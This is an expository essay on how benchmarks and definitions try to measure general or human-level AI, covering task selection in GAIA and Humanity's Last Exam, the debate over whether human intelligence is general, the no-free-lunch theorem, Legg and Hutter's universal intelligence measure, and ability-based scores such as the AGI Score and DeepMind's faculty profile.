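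GAIA avoids the bias towards paid work and specialist knowledge, but it includes only questions with one short, factual answer, so that a computer can mark them. The assistant has to browse websites but never has to book a meeting or post a comment, partly because the designers did not want to fill real websites with spam. All the questions are in English. Someone with a human assistant would probably also want help with writing a tactful email or choosing between two flats, tasks that have no single correct answer. There is no register of everyday questions to draw from, so the designers and their annotators thought of the 466 questions themselves, and one of their criteria was that the questions should be challenging for current AI systems.

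### Questions for experts

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* from specialists. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, with a $500,000 prize fund to encourage them. The public version has 2,500 questions. One is about how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird. Another, mentioned by Riemer and Peter (2026) in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, requires translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone.

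Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models. If the models answered correctly, the organisers rejected the question. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and human reviewers chose the final set from these.

The exam therefore contains only expert questions that the models of the time got wrong, and this can distort comparisons between models. Suppose the organisers start with 1,000 questions and screen them with a single model, A, which gets 800 right. They keep the other 200, so A scores zero on the exam. Model B also gets 800 of the original 1,000 right, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's, so it gets about 160 of the 200 right, a score of 80%. The exam results alone would make B look vastly better than A, although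 the two did equally well on the original questions. The real effect should be smaller, because models often make the same mistakes and the organisers used several of them for screening.

In early 2025, the eight models that Phan and colleagues report on scored between 2.7% and 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, and all but one scored below 10%. Phan and colleagues say these scores are low "partially by design". The models scored above zero because they answer inconsistently and sometimes get a question right on a second try. By October 2026, the best score in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, an independent ranking, was 61.4%, by Claude Opus 5.5. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company now lists the full exam among its legacy tests and uses a 1,000-question version in its main index.

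The rise from single digits to 61.4% is real progress, since the newer models can answer questions that the older ones could not. But it does not mean that AI went from having a few percent of experts' knowledge to having most of it. The older models could already answer many other questions that draw on expert knowledge, and the organisers had removed those questions from the test.

Phan and colleagues write that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but "would not alone suggest" AGI. *The Benchmark Trap* nevertheless uses the exam as an example of how benchmarks encourage a myth of human-like AI. That seems a fairer criticism of how people use the results than of what the designers wrote.

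### What 300 passes establish

Mialon and colleagues keep the answers to 300 of their questions secret, so that developers cannot train models on them. Suppose a system passes a benchmark of 300 tasks without a single failure, and suppose that the designers, unlike those of any benchmark described so far, drew the tasks at random from a frame. If the system would fail a proportion p of the tasks in the frame, its chance of passing all 300 is

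(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If a system fails 1% of the tasks in the frame, its chance of passing all 300 sampled tasks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If it fails more, the chance is lower. After a perfect result, statisticians would therefore say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about 1% of the tasks in the frame.

Now suppose the frame covers only 60% of the things people can do. The result reveals nothing directly about the other 40%, and in the worst case the system fails all of it. The failure rate over the whole domain could then be as high as

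0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 100% = 40.6%,

or about 41%. A longer test would barely help. If the system passed 3,000 tasks in a row, the failure rate within the frame would be below about 0.1%, but the worst case for the whole domain would still be just over 40%.

The worst case may be very unlikely. If the missing 40% is much like the rest, the system will fail about as rarely there. But designers need some reason to expect this, and a single capacity behind the 300 passes would be one, so general intelligence can enter at the first step. Someone who doubts that such a capacity exists could still argue that particular missing tasks resemble tested ones, for instance that reading bus timetables is like reading train timetables, but they would have to argue this for each kind of missing task. Designers who only want to describe performance within the frame need neither argument.

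People who set exams for humans routinely rely on success in the exam carrying over to other tasks. A law exam doesn't test whether candidates can recognise a face or remember what they did yesterday, because nearly everyone who sits it can. Davis points out that human tests in general are designed on the assumption that the people taking them share the basic features of human intelligence. An AI system may not share them, so a result that would be good evidence about a person can be poor evidence about a machine.

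### Any task and most tasks

Some definitions of AGI require a system to do any cognitive task a human can do, and others require only most of them. The difference matters for sampling because a single failure refutes the claim that a system can do any task, but passing every task in a sample doesn't prove it. A system that failed only 0.1% of tasks would still fail 1,000 in a domain of a million. The people who answered GAIA's questions wouldn't meet a strict reading of "any" either, since they got 8% of them wrong.

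Sampling can support a claim about "most tasks" if "most" means more than half. If the frame covered 60% of the domain, a system that passed 300 sampled tasks in a row would be able to do at least 99% of that 60%, or 59.4% of the domain, even if it failed every task outside the frame. If the frame covered only half of the domain, the minimum would be 49.5%, and the claim would no longer follow. Nobody knows how much of the domain any real benchmark covers, because measuring that would require a complete list of the tasks humans can do, and no such list exists.

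It is also unclear what counts as being able to do a task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The prompts came in families of four closely related versions, and the average for those five models fell to 85.8% when a model had to be consistently right across a whole family. A model that usually counts the mugs correctly can do the task in one sense, but it isn't consistent enough for someone who relies on it every day.

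Easy prompts like these usefully correct for the focus on expert exams, but they are not a fair sample of easy tasks either. The designers began with failures that people had shared on social media. They kept a new prompt only if at least one model on a panel got it wrong at least once in four tries, and another criterion was "shock value". Humanity's Last Exam also selected for tasks that models fail. Selecting tasks this way is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it cannot show how common they are.

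The required success rate also varies by task. Raji and colleagues quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's point that 80% accuracy might be enough for a botanist classifying irises, while someone deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat needs 99% or more. A claim that a system can do most tasks therefore depends on somebody's judgement about how much failure is acceptable in each task.

### Choosing tasks as a choice of values

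Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that such judgements are unavoidable because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. To call someone healthy, for example, is to describe their body and also to judge that it is in a good state. People who disagree about what counts as a good state may never agree on a definition of health. Similarly, a list of tasks for human-level AI expresses a view about which abilities are worth having.

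Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that OpenAI's definition of AGI, which counts only economically valuable work, assumes that other work is worth less. Definitions also differ on physical tasks. Some include a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee, while a well-known Google DeepMind framework leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard favouring mental over physical tasks as a value judgement that could influence which systems people build. They object to designers presenting value judgements as technical decisions, because this discourages anyone else from having a say, but they don't think designers should try to avoid making such judgements.

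*The Benchmark Trap* focuses more on what happens after a benchmark becomes popular. Laboratories compete for the top score, so the choice of tasks affects what they build, and outsiders start to treat the scores as facts about what AI can do. The paper cites an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, which found that several had too many questions about men and about Western places. A model could do very well on these and still be much less useful to someone in Lagos asking about local history.

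At least one recent benchmark has openly stated priorities. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, say it would be a mistake to choose tasks by each industry's share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, so they test eleven, including chip design and finance, and intentionally leave out government, real estate and insurance. Readers with other priorities can see what is missing. But Kan and colleagues also say they want the best benchmark in the world for "general agentic capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with leaving out three large industries because less money is at stake.

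Designers can reply that every test uses a sample of tasks, and that somebody has to choose them. A driving test covers a few miles of road, and someone decided that parking matters more than towing a caravan, but nobody thinks this makes the test worthless. The reply is correct within limits, because a selection can reflect someone's values and still produce accurate results about the tasks selected.

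Driving examiners can check whether people who pass have fewer accidents than people who fail, and change the test if not. Designers of a benchmark for everything a human can do have no comparable outcome to check against, because any outcome they pick, such as profits or user satisfaction, covers only part of what people can do and reflects another judgement about what matters.

How much the choice of tasks matters also depends on whether general intelligence exists. If one capacity explained success at nearly everything, two very different sets of tasks would rank systems in much the same order, provided each set was varied and tested that capacity well. A designer who valued caregiving and one who valued chip design could then still agree about which system was the most capable. If there is no such capacity, their rankings could differ completely, and there would be no fact about which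 of them had measured overall ability correctly. Designers who dismiss the objection by saying that the exact tasks hardly matter are therefore assuming something very like what is in dispute.

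## Whether human ability is general

Benchmark designers who measure AI against people often treat people as the model of general intelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks this is a mistake. In a conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that people use "AGI" to mean human-level AI, and that the term carries a "hidden assumption that human intelligence is general". He thinks human intelligence is very specialized because evolution kept the abilities that helped the species survive.

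LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. He says he disagrees only with the word "general".

### The circularity argument

LeCun and three co-authors make the case at more length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They discuss two reasons people give for calling humans general. One is that an average educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that human intelligence can specialize in any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They say both reasons involve the same error, "circularly defining generality in human terms" and then holding humanity up as the example.

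If "general" means able to do the range of things humans do, then humans are general by definition, and calling them general doesn't show how wide that range is. Similarly, the owner of a hardware shop could define a complete stock of tools as whatever is on her shelves, then advertise the only complete stock in town. The advertisement would be true, but it wouldn't help a customer who wants to know whether she sells pipe cutters.

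The circularity makes the claim empty rather than false, so Goldfeder and colleagues need other evidence that the human range is narrow. One piece of evidence is Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is hard for people and easy for computers. They think walking feels easy because human survival depended on it, not because it is simple. If so, people's sense of which tasks are easy is a poor guide to what share of all possible tasks they can do. Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that many animals have abilities that people lack or have only weakly, such as finding their way by echoes.

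### The chess argument

Their best-known example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he "is not objectively good at chess" but only good by human standards, since a programmer can now write a much stronger chess program without great difficulty. LeCun makes the same point by noting that a $30 gadget can beat almost anyone. He attributes this to the limits of human memory, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025). With about 30 legal moves at each turn, the next two moves by each side can go about 810,000 ways, which is more than people can keep track of.

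The example shows that the best human performance at one task is far below what is possible. But generality is about how many tasks someone does well, and a person can do thousands of things fairly well without being the best at any of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues could correctly reply that "well" needs a standard, and that the usual standard is other people. But if the standard were the best machine, human ability would become less general every time someone wrote a better program. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, would have counted as good at chess until the computer Deep Blue beat him in 1997, and as bad at it afterwards, although his play was the same.

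### Sorting the definitions of AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues also assess well-known definitions against three requirements. A definition must be feasible, meaning that a system could in theory satisfy it; consistent, meaning that anything it calls general really is general; and assessable, meaning that there is a clear way to measure progress.

None of the seven entries on their list passes. They call four inconsistent, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, because matching a well-educated adult does not make a system general. They call two infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform strongly on such a vast range of tasks. They call the last, OpenAI's definition, unassessable because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

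OpenAI's wording about economically valuable work appears twice on the list. In the other entry, Goldfeder and colleagues credit it to a different paper and call it inconsistent because it covers only some tasks. The two verdicts are compatible, since a definition can fail in several ways and each entry gives only one reason, but this makes the list less of a classification than it appears.

The larger problem is that hardly any definition of AGI could satisfy Goldfeder and colleagues. They call a definition infeasible if it covers everything computable and inconsistent if it covers less, because they read "general" as "without limits". People don't normally use the word that way. A general practitioner, for example, treats many kinds of illness but doesn't perform heart surgery. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has written that human intelligence is general only "in a limited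 sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but it is consistent if "general" has its ordinary meaning.

They anticipate the complaint that they are quibbling about a word. They reply that the name of a field's goal matters, because researchers who think humans are general may settle for imitating them and neglect useful things that no human can do. This worry about research priorities is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a benchmark made of human tasks gives wrong results. Even the goal they propose instead, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, includes exceeding humans at every task humans can do.

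### What a brain could learn in principle

After LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, publicly replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect." The Decoder reports that Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it learns, but argued that the brain's architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In this sense, he said, brains are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can.

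Hassabis also drew the opposite conclusion from the chess example. Carlsen has limited time and memory, so he can't be expected to play perfectly. Hassabis was impressed that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither universal intelligence nor the kind Hassabis describes. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say that even if brains were, people could handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems" because their memory, time and attention are finite.

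Suppose a task is to hear the answers to ten yes-or-no questions and respond yes or no according to some rule. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. A very patient person could memorize any one of these rules as a table with 1,024 entries. With 30 questions, the table would have more than a billion entries, and nobody could memorize it. People could still learn a rule with a simple pattern, such as "say yes if most of the answers are yes", but almost none of the possible rules have such a pattern.

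Goldfeder and colleagues make the stronger argument about Turing machines. A cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but nobody would call it generally intelligent just because it can run any program that fits in its memory. Running a program is different from working out from experience which program would solve a problem.

Hassabis's point about invention is stronger because it concerns what people have actually done. They have learned to do many things their ancestors never had to do. But building a 747 took thousands of people, with machines and written records, so it is better evidence of humanity's abilities than of a single brain's.

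The "tiny sliver" also depends on counting every possible rule equally, including the patternless ones that nobody would want to learn. LeCun and his co-authors rely on a theorem that counts problems the same way.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert published a "no free lunch" theorem about learning from examples. He showed that all learning methods are equally accurate on cases they have not seen, when accuracy is averaged equally over every possible problem. LeCun concludes from theorems of this kind that there can never be a completely general intelligence, because any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. Goldfeder and colleagues use these theorems to reject definitions of AGI that cover everything computable.

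Three data points are enough to show how the theorem works. A train is either on time or late each morning. Someone sees whether it is late on Monday and Tuesday and has to predict Wednesday. The three days have eight possible outcomes. The last two columns of the table show whether two opposite rules predict Wednesday correctly.

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
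|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | On time | On time | Right | Wrong |
| On time | On time | Late | Wrong | Right |
| On time | Late | On time | Wrong | Right |
| On time | Late | Late | Right | Wrong |
| Late | On time | On time | Right | Wrong |
| Late | On time | Late | Wrong | Right |
| Late | Late | On time | Wrong | Right |
| Late | Late | Late | Right | Wrong |

Each rule is right in four of the eight cases, or 50%, and so are all 16 possible rules for predicting Wednesday from the first two days. Whatever happens on Monday and Tuesday, the train may or may not be late on Wednesday, and any prediction is right in exactly one of those two cases.

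Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give the general formula in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. With k possible labels, every method is wrong on average in (k − 1)/k of the unseen cases, which is nine out of ten if the task is to recognize handwritten digits.

Real software reads digits far better than that. Lattimore and Hutter attribute the discrepancy to the theorem's assumption that all possibilities are equally likely. Under that assumption, the past is no evidence about the future. Even if the sky had been blue for 1,000 years, it would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

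Suppose instead that trains on this line tend to have good weeks and bad weeks. The two cases in which all three days are the same each have a probability of 30%, and the other six share the remaining 40% equally. "Same as Tuesday" is now right about 73% of the time, and "Opposite of Tuesday" about 27%. The theorem is still true, but the cases in which "Same as Tuesday" is wrong are now mostly unlikely ones.

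Computer scientists describe this kind of regularity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million ones in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because the shortest way to produce them is to list them.

Nearly all possible data is like the coin tosses. A formula in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) implies that fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Almost all the problems in an average over all possible problems therefore have no pattern to learn.

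Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems have a lot of structure in common. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to make useful predictions, even though the tables had nothing resembling a visual layout. In another, the language model GPT-3 strongly favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, and even untrained language models favoured simplicity. A learner with this preference can do well on many apparently unrelated problems if most of them have simple patterns.

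These experiments used datasets that people had collected, presumably because they expected to find patterns in them. The experiments are good evidence that one learner can handle many of the problems people care about, but not that it could handle every problem. Lattimore and Hutter proved that some method beats guessing if simple problems are more likely than complex ones, but they call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be very small.

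LeCun is therefore right that no learner can be good at every possible task. But the theorem does not show that the human range is narrow, or that a machine could not do well at nearly all the tasks that come up in practice.

Goldfeder and colleagues also offer an informal version of the theorem, in which a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each. This assumes that each task needs its own share, but learning to read, for example, helps with thousands of tasks. They acknowledge that related tasks can help each other, but add that learning one task can make a system worse at another. They expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to do worse at each than a specialist. They may be right, just as a heart surgeon is better at heart surgery than a general practitioner, but a system can be general without outperforming every specialist.

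### Universal intelligence

Generality can also be defined without mentioning humans at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program. They turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

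- **π** is the agent.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a simulated world, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, measured in bits on a chosen computer called the reference machine.
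- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and giving each the same positive weight would make the total weight infinite. Legg and Hutter point out that the weights are also why the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply here.

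Suppose there were only two environments, a coin-guessing game with a complexity of 3 bits and a maze with a complexity of 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. If agent X's expected reward is 0.9 in the coin game and 0.1 in the maze, its universal intelligence is about 0.113. Agent Y, whose expected rewards are 0.1 and 0.9, scores about 0.013.

By this measure Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because it can only play chess. A simple program that keeps a tally of which actions have brought rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter do not know how well people would score. They suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain handles information from the senses and is "quite specialised".

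Goldfeder and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter as saying that human intelligence is "far too limited", but Legg and Hutter use those words to criticize the habit of calling machines intelligent only when they resemble humans. Their remark about the brain would have been a better citation.

The definition avoids the circularity argument because the formula does not refer to humans. It also does not assume that a single capacity causes good performance. Legg and Hutter would count even a gigantic look-up table as intelligent if it did well in enough environments. In Dhar and colleagues' terms, the definition measures generality with a particular choice of task environment, and it does not require realism.

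Nobody can use the formula directly as a test, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents a practical version that tests agents on randomly generated programs.

### The choice of reference machine

A more fundamental problem is that complexity depends on the reference machine, and choosing one is roughly like choosing a programming language. A task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. On a different machine, the maze might take 3 bits and the coin game 10, which would swap the tasks' weights and therefore the agents' scores. Y would then count as more than eight times as intelligent as X, although neither agent has changed.

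The complexity of anything can differ only by a limited amount between two given machines. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, so even a 10-bit limit would allow the weight to change by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They construct an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to the maximum reward forever. Then they choose a second reference machine that gives this environment almost all of the weight. On that machine, AIXI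 scores close to 0, while any agent that makes a different first move scores close to 1.

They can use a similar method to bring any agent that a computer could run close to the top of the ranking, including one that does nothing. They conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

A defender could say that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One researcher tried to find a preferred machine by comparing how easily each machine can simulate the others, but found that this method doesn't identify one. Another idea is to accept only machines that are easy to translate to and from a standard one, but someone has to choose the standard.

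Legg and Veness are more hopeful. The first simple machine they tried gave sensible results, which changed little when they modified the machine slightly. They admit that this is only one data point, and describe the measure's dependence on the machine as perhaps its most worrying potential problem.

Even if researchers agreed on a machine, the score would weight environments strangely. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, about a dozen characters of text, determine almost all of an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Tasks as complex as running a school or treating a patient would therefore count for almost nothing.

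Legg and Hutter removed humans from the definition of intelligence, but someone still has to decide how much each task counts. In their definition, the weights depend on the choice of reference machine, which is harder to see than a choice of human tasks and not obviously less arbitrary.

### Human tasks as a yardstick

Human ability appears to be broad, since people have learned to do many things that evolution did not prepare them for. It is also limited, as the billion-entry table shows. Neither fact establishes that the breadth comes from a single capacity, because a brain made of many specialized parts could be just as versatile.

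A benchmark of human tasks can measure how much of the range of human ability a system covers, even if that ability is not general. Its designers can describe the result as "human-level" without calling it "general".

Treating a benchmark's human baseline as evidence that people are general calls for caution. Designers normally leave out tasks that nobody can do, because a human baseline of zero is useless for comparison. People then do well on the remaining tasks, as they did on GAIA's everyday questions. If people could do 90 of the 100 tasks on a benchmark, and the designers replaced a random half with tasks people can't do, such as working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence in a few minutes, the human score would fall to about 45. Neither score shows how general people really are, because each depends on which tasks the designers included.

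A scale with humans at the top also cannot show what a system does beyond the human range. A system might predict protein shapes and find faults in power grids faster than any team of engineers, but be unable to plan a birthday party. A benchmark of human tasks would record only the failure to plan the party. That may be what an employer needs to know when deciding whether a machine can take over someone's job, but a laboratory looking for a new drug may care more about the tasks that people can't do.

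## Tests built from a list of human mental abilities

Psychologists have lists of the mental abilities people use to do tasks, though nobody has a complete list of the tasks themselves. If planning a wedding and repairing a boiler both use the same ten or so abilities, such as memory and reasoning, a benchmark could test those abilities instead of every task. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a test of this kind in October 2025, and Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed another in March 2026.

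### Where the list comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues use Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. It grew out of more than a century of research that gave many tests to the same people and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who can repeat a long string of digits usually do well at repeating a list of words, so both count as tests of short-term memory. The resulting hierarchy has narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom, broad ones such as visual processing above them, and a single general factor that summarises them all at the top. Since the late 1990s, almost all major intelligence tests that a psychologist gives to one person at a time have followed the theory.

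A list of abilities derived from data is a better basis for a benchmark than tasks suggested by colleagues, as in GLUE. But factor analysis can only find abilities in which people differ. Nearly every adult knows that a cup hidden behind a box is still there, so a test of this would give everyone the same score, and factor analysis would miss this ability even though a machine might lack it. Hendrycks and colleagues test some of these abilities by adding questions about obvious facts, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, and videos in which the system must spot impossible events.

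CHC theory also leaves open which abilities to test. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten abilities in the AGI test with a list of 16 by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. McGrew's list includes smell, touch and bodily movement, which the AGI test omits because its designers want to measure the mind, not sensors or limbs. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) starts from the same theory, but half of its score for generality depends on sensory and motor abilities. A chatbot that only reads and writes could therefore do reasonably well on the AGI test and badly on the generality score.

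### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten abilities 10 percentage points and call the total the AGI Score. They divide each ability's points among narrower tests. In reasoning, for instance, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or think) are worth 2 each, and adapting to unstated rules and planning are worth 1 each.

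| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
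| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the same shape after a rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain the gaps in more detail in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, thinks ordinary engineering can close most of them. The exception is the zero score for long-term memory storage. Developers freeze a model after training, so it cannot permanently learn anything from the people who use it. A model can keep a long conversation in its working memory, but this becomes impractical over weeks or months. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds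 "capability contortions" and don't give credit for them.

Hendrycks and colleagues set the human baseline of 100% at a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the test, rather than at the scores of a group of people. A degree alone is not enough, and many graduates would presumably lose points on calculus, musical judgement or mentally rotating shapes. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

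The test describes tasks without fixing a set of questions, so it is not quite a benchmark in the usual sense. Anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but it also makes the scores harder to reproduce, since two assessors may arrive at different totals.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score describes a 2025 model and is a poor guide to current ones. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

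### How much a strength can make up for a weakness

Adding up the ten ability scores lets strengths offset weaknesses. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics add as much to its total as full marks for long-term memory would. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the total could mislead, because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

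A geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, lowers the result more for weak scores than an ordinary average does. Systems C and D from the earlier example both have an ordinary average of 70, but C's uneven scores of 95, 95 and 20 give it a geometric mean of about 56.5, while D's is still 70. Because the scores are multiplied, GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage makes its geometric mean zero, although its ordinary average is 57%.

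Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. With n scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and when p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. System C's harmonic mean is only about 42. Fourati averages the results over every value of p from −1 to 1, and calls this a measure of coherence. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (Fourati's calculation starts from a slightly higher total for GPT-5, 58%.)

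Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area. Reasoning depends on working memory, for example, so excellent logic is of limited use to someone who keeps losing track of the premises. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the abstract puzzles, are closer to the 24% than to the ordinary average of 58%. Two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. If the puzzles had been easier, the scores might have been closer to 58%.

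The formula is also overly sensitive to scores near zero. Negative powers of zero are undefined, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of a full score. If GPT-5 improved from 0% to 1% on long-term memory storage and stayed the same on everything else, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 57.1%, but its coherence, calculated from the published scores, would rise from about 23% to about 36%.

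The result can depend just as much on how the abilities are divided. McGrew's list of 16 treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5's scores of 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval would have become a combined score of 20%. Its ordinary average over the resulting nine abilities would have changed little, to 61%, but its geometric mean would have risen from zero to about 54%. Separating the two abilities makes sense because GPT-5 can recall old facts but cannot store new ones. Even so, the zero is less convincing if it depends on that separation.

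People with uneven abilities are also a problem for the stricter methods. A blind barrister might score zero for visual processing, and her geometric mean would then be zero however high her other scores were. Few people would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. She has found other ways to do most of what sighted lawyers do, and an ordinary average allows strengths to offset a weakness in this way.

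How much one ability can compensate for another depends on the work. A system that forgets everything overnight could be excellent at translating short documents but very bad at running a school. Averaging over all possible work would require deciding how common each kind is, which raises the problem of choosing tasks again.

### A profile of ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues avoid combining the abilities. Their framework develops *Levels of AGI*, a grid that Google DeepMind published in 2023. The grid had separate scales for performance and breadth, so a superb chess program could rank high for performance and still count as narrow. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), the grid placed the leading language models of the time at "Emerging AGI", the lowest AGI level, and no public system at the next level, "Competent AGI". Burnell and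 colleagues propose a way to test where a system stands.

It lists eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Problem solving and social cognition are the last two of the ten faculties, and each combines several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores. The experiments, imaging and patient studies can reveal abilities that all healthy adults share, which factor analysis alone would miss. Burnell and colleagues present the list as a hypothesis. They expect machines to have some abilities that people lack, and say machines may not need every ability that people have.

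Evaluators first test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions its developers have not seen, and have an independent party check the results. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty and publish the ten percentages as a profile.

The adults should be representative of the population, except that all should have completed upper secondary education (high school in the US). This baseline is much more definite than "a well-educated adult", but it is still a choice. Adding people who left school earlier would probably raise a system's percentages without any change in the system. Aguilera Briones points out that phrases like "better than the average human" also leave out the conditions of access and effort.

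The conditions matter most when a system can use tools. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But if the system looks up a historical date online, the test measures searching, not memory. They suggest at least giving the human sample the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to measure the underlying abilities, treat online search as another way of hiding a weak memory. A chatbot with a search engine might therefore do well on history in the first evaluation and badly in the second.

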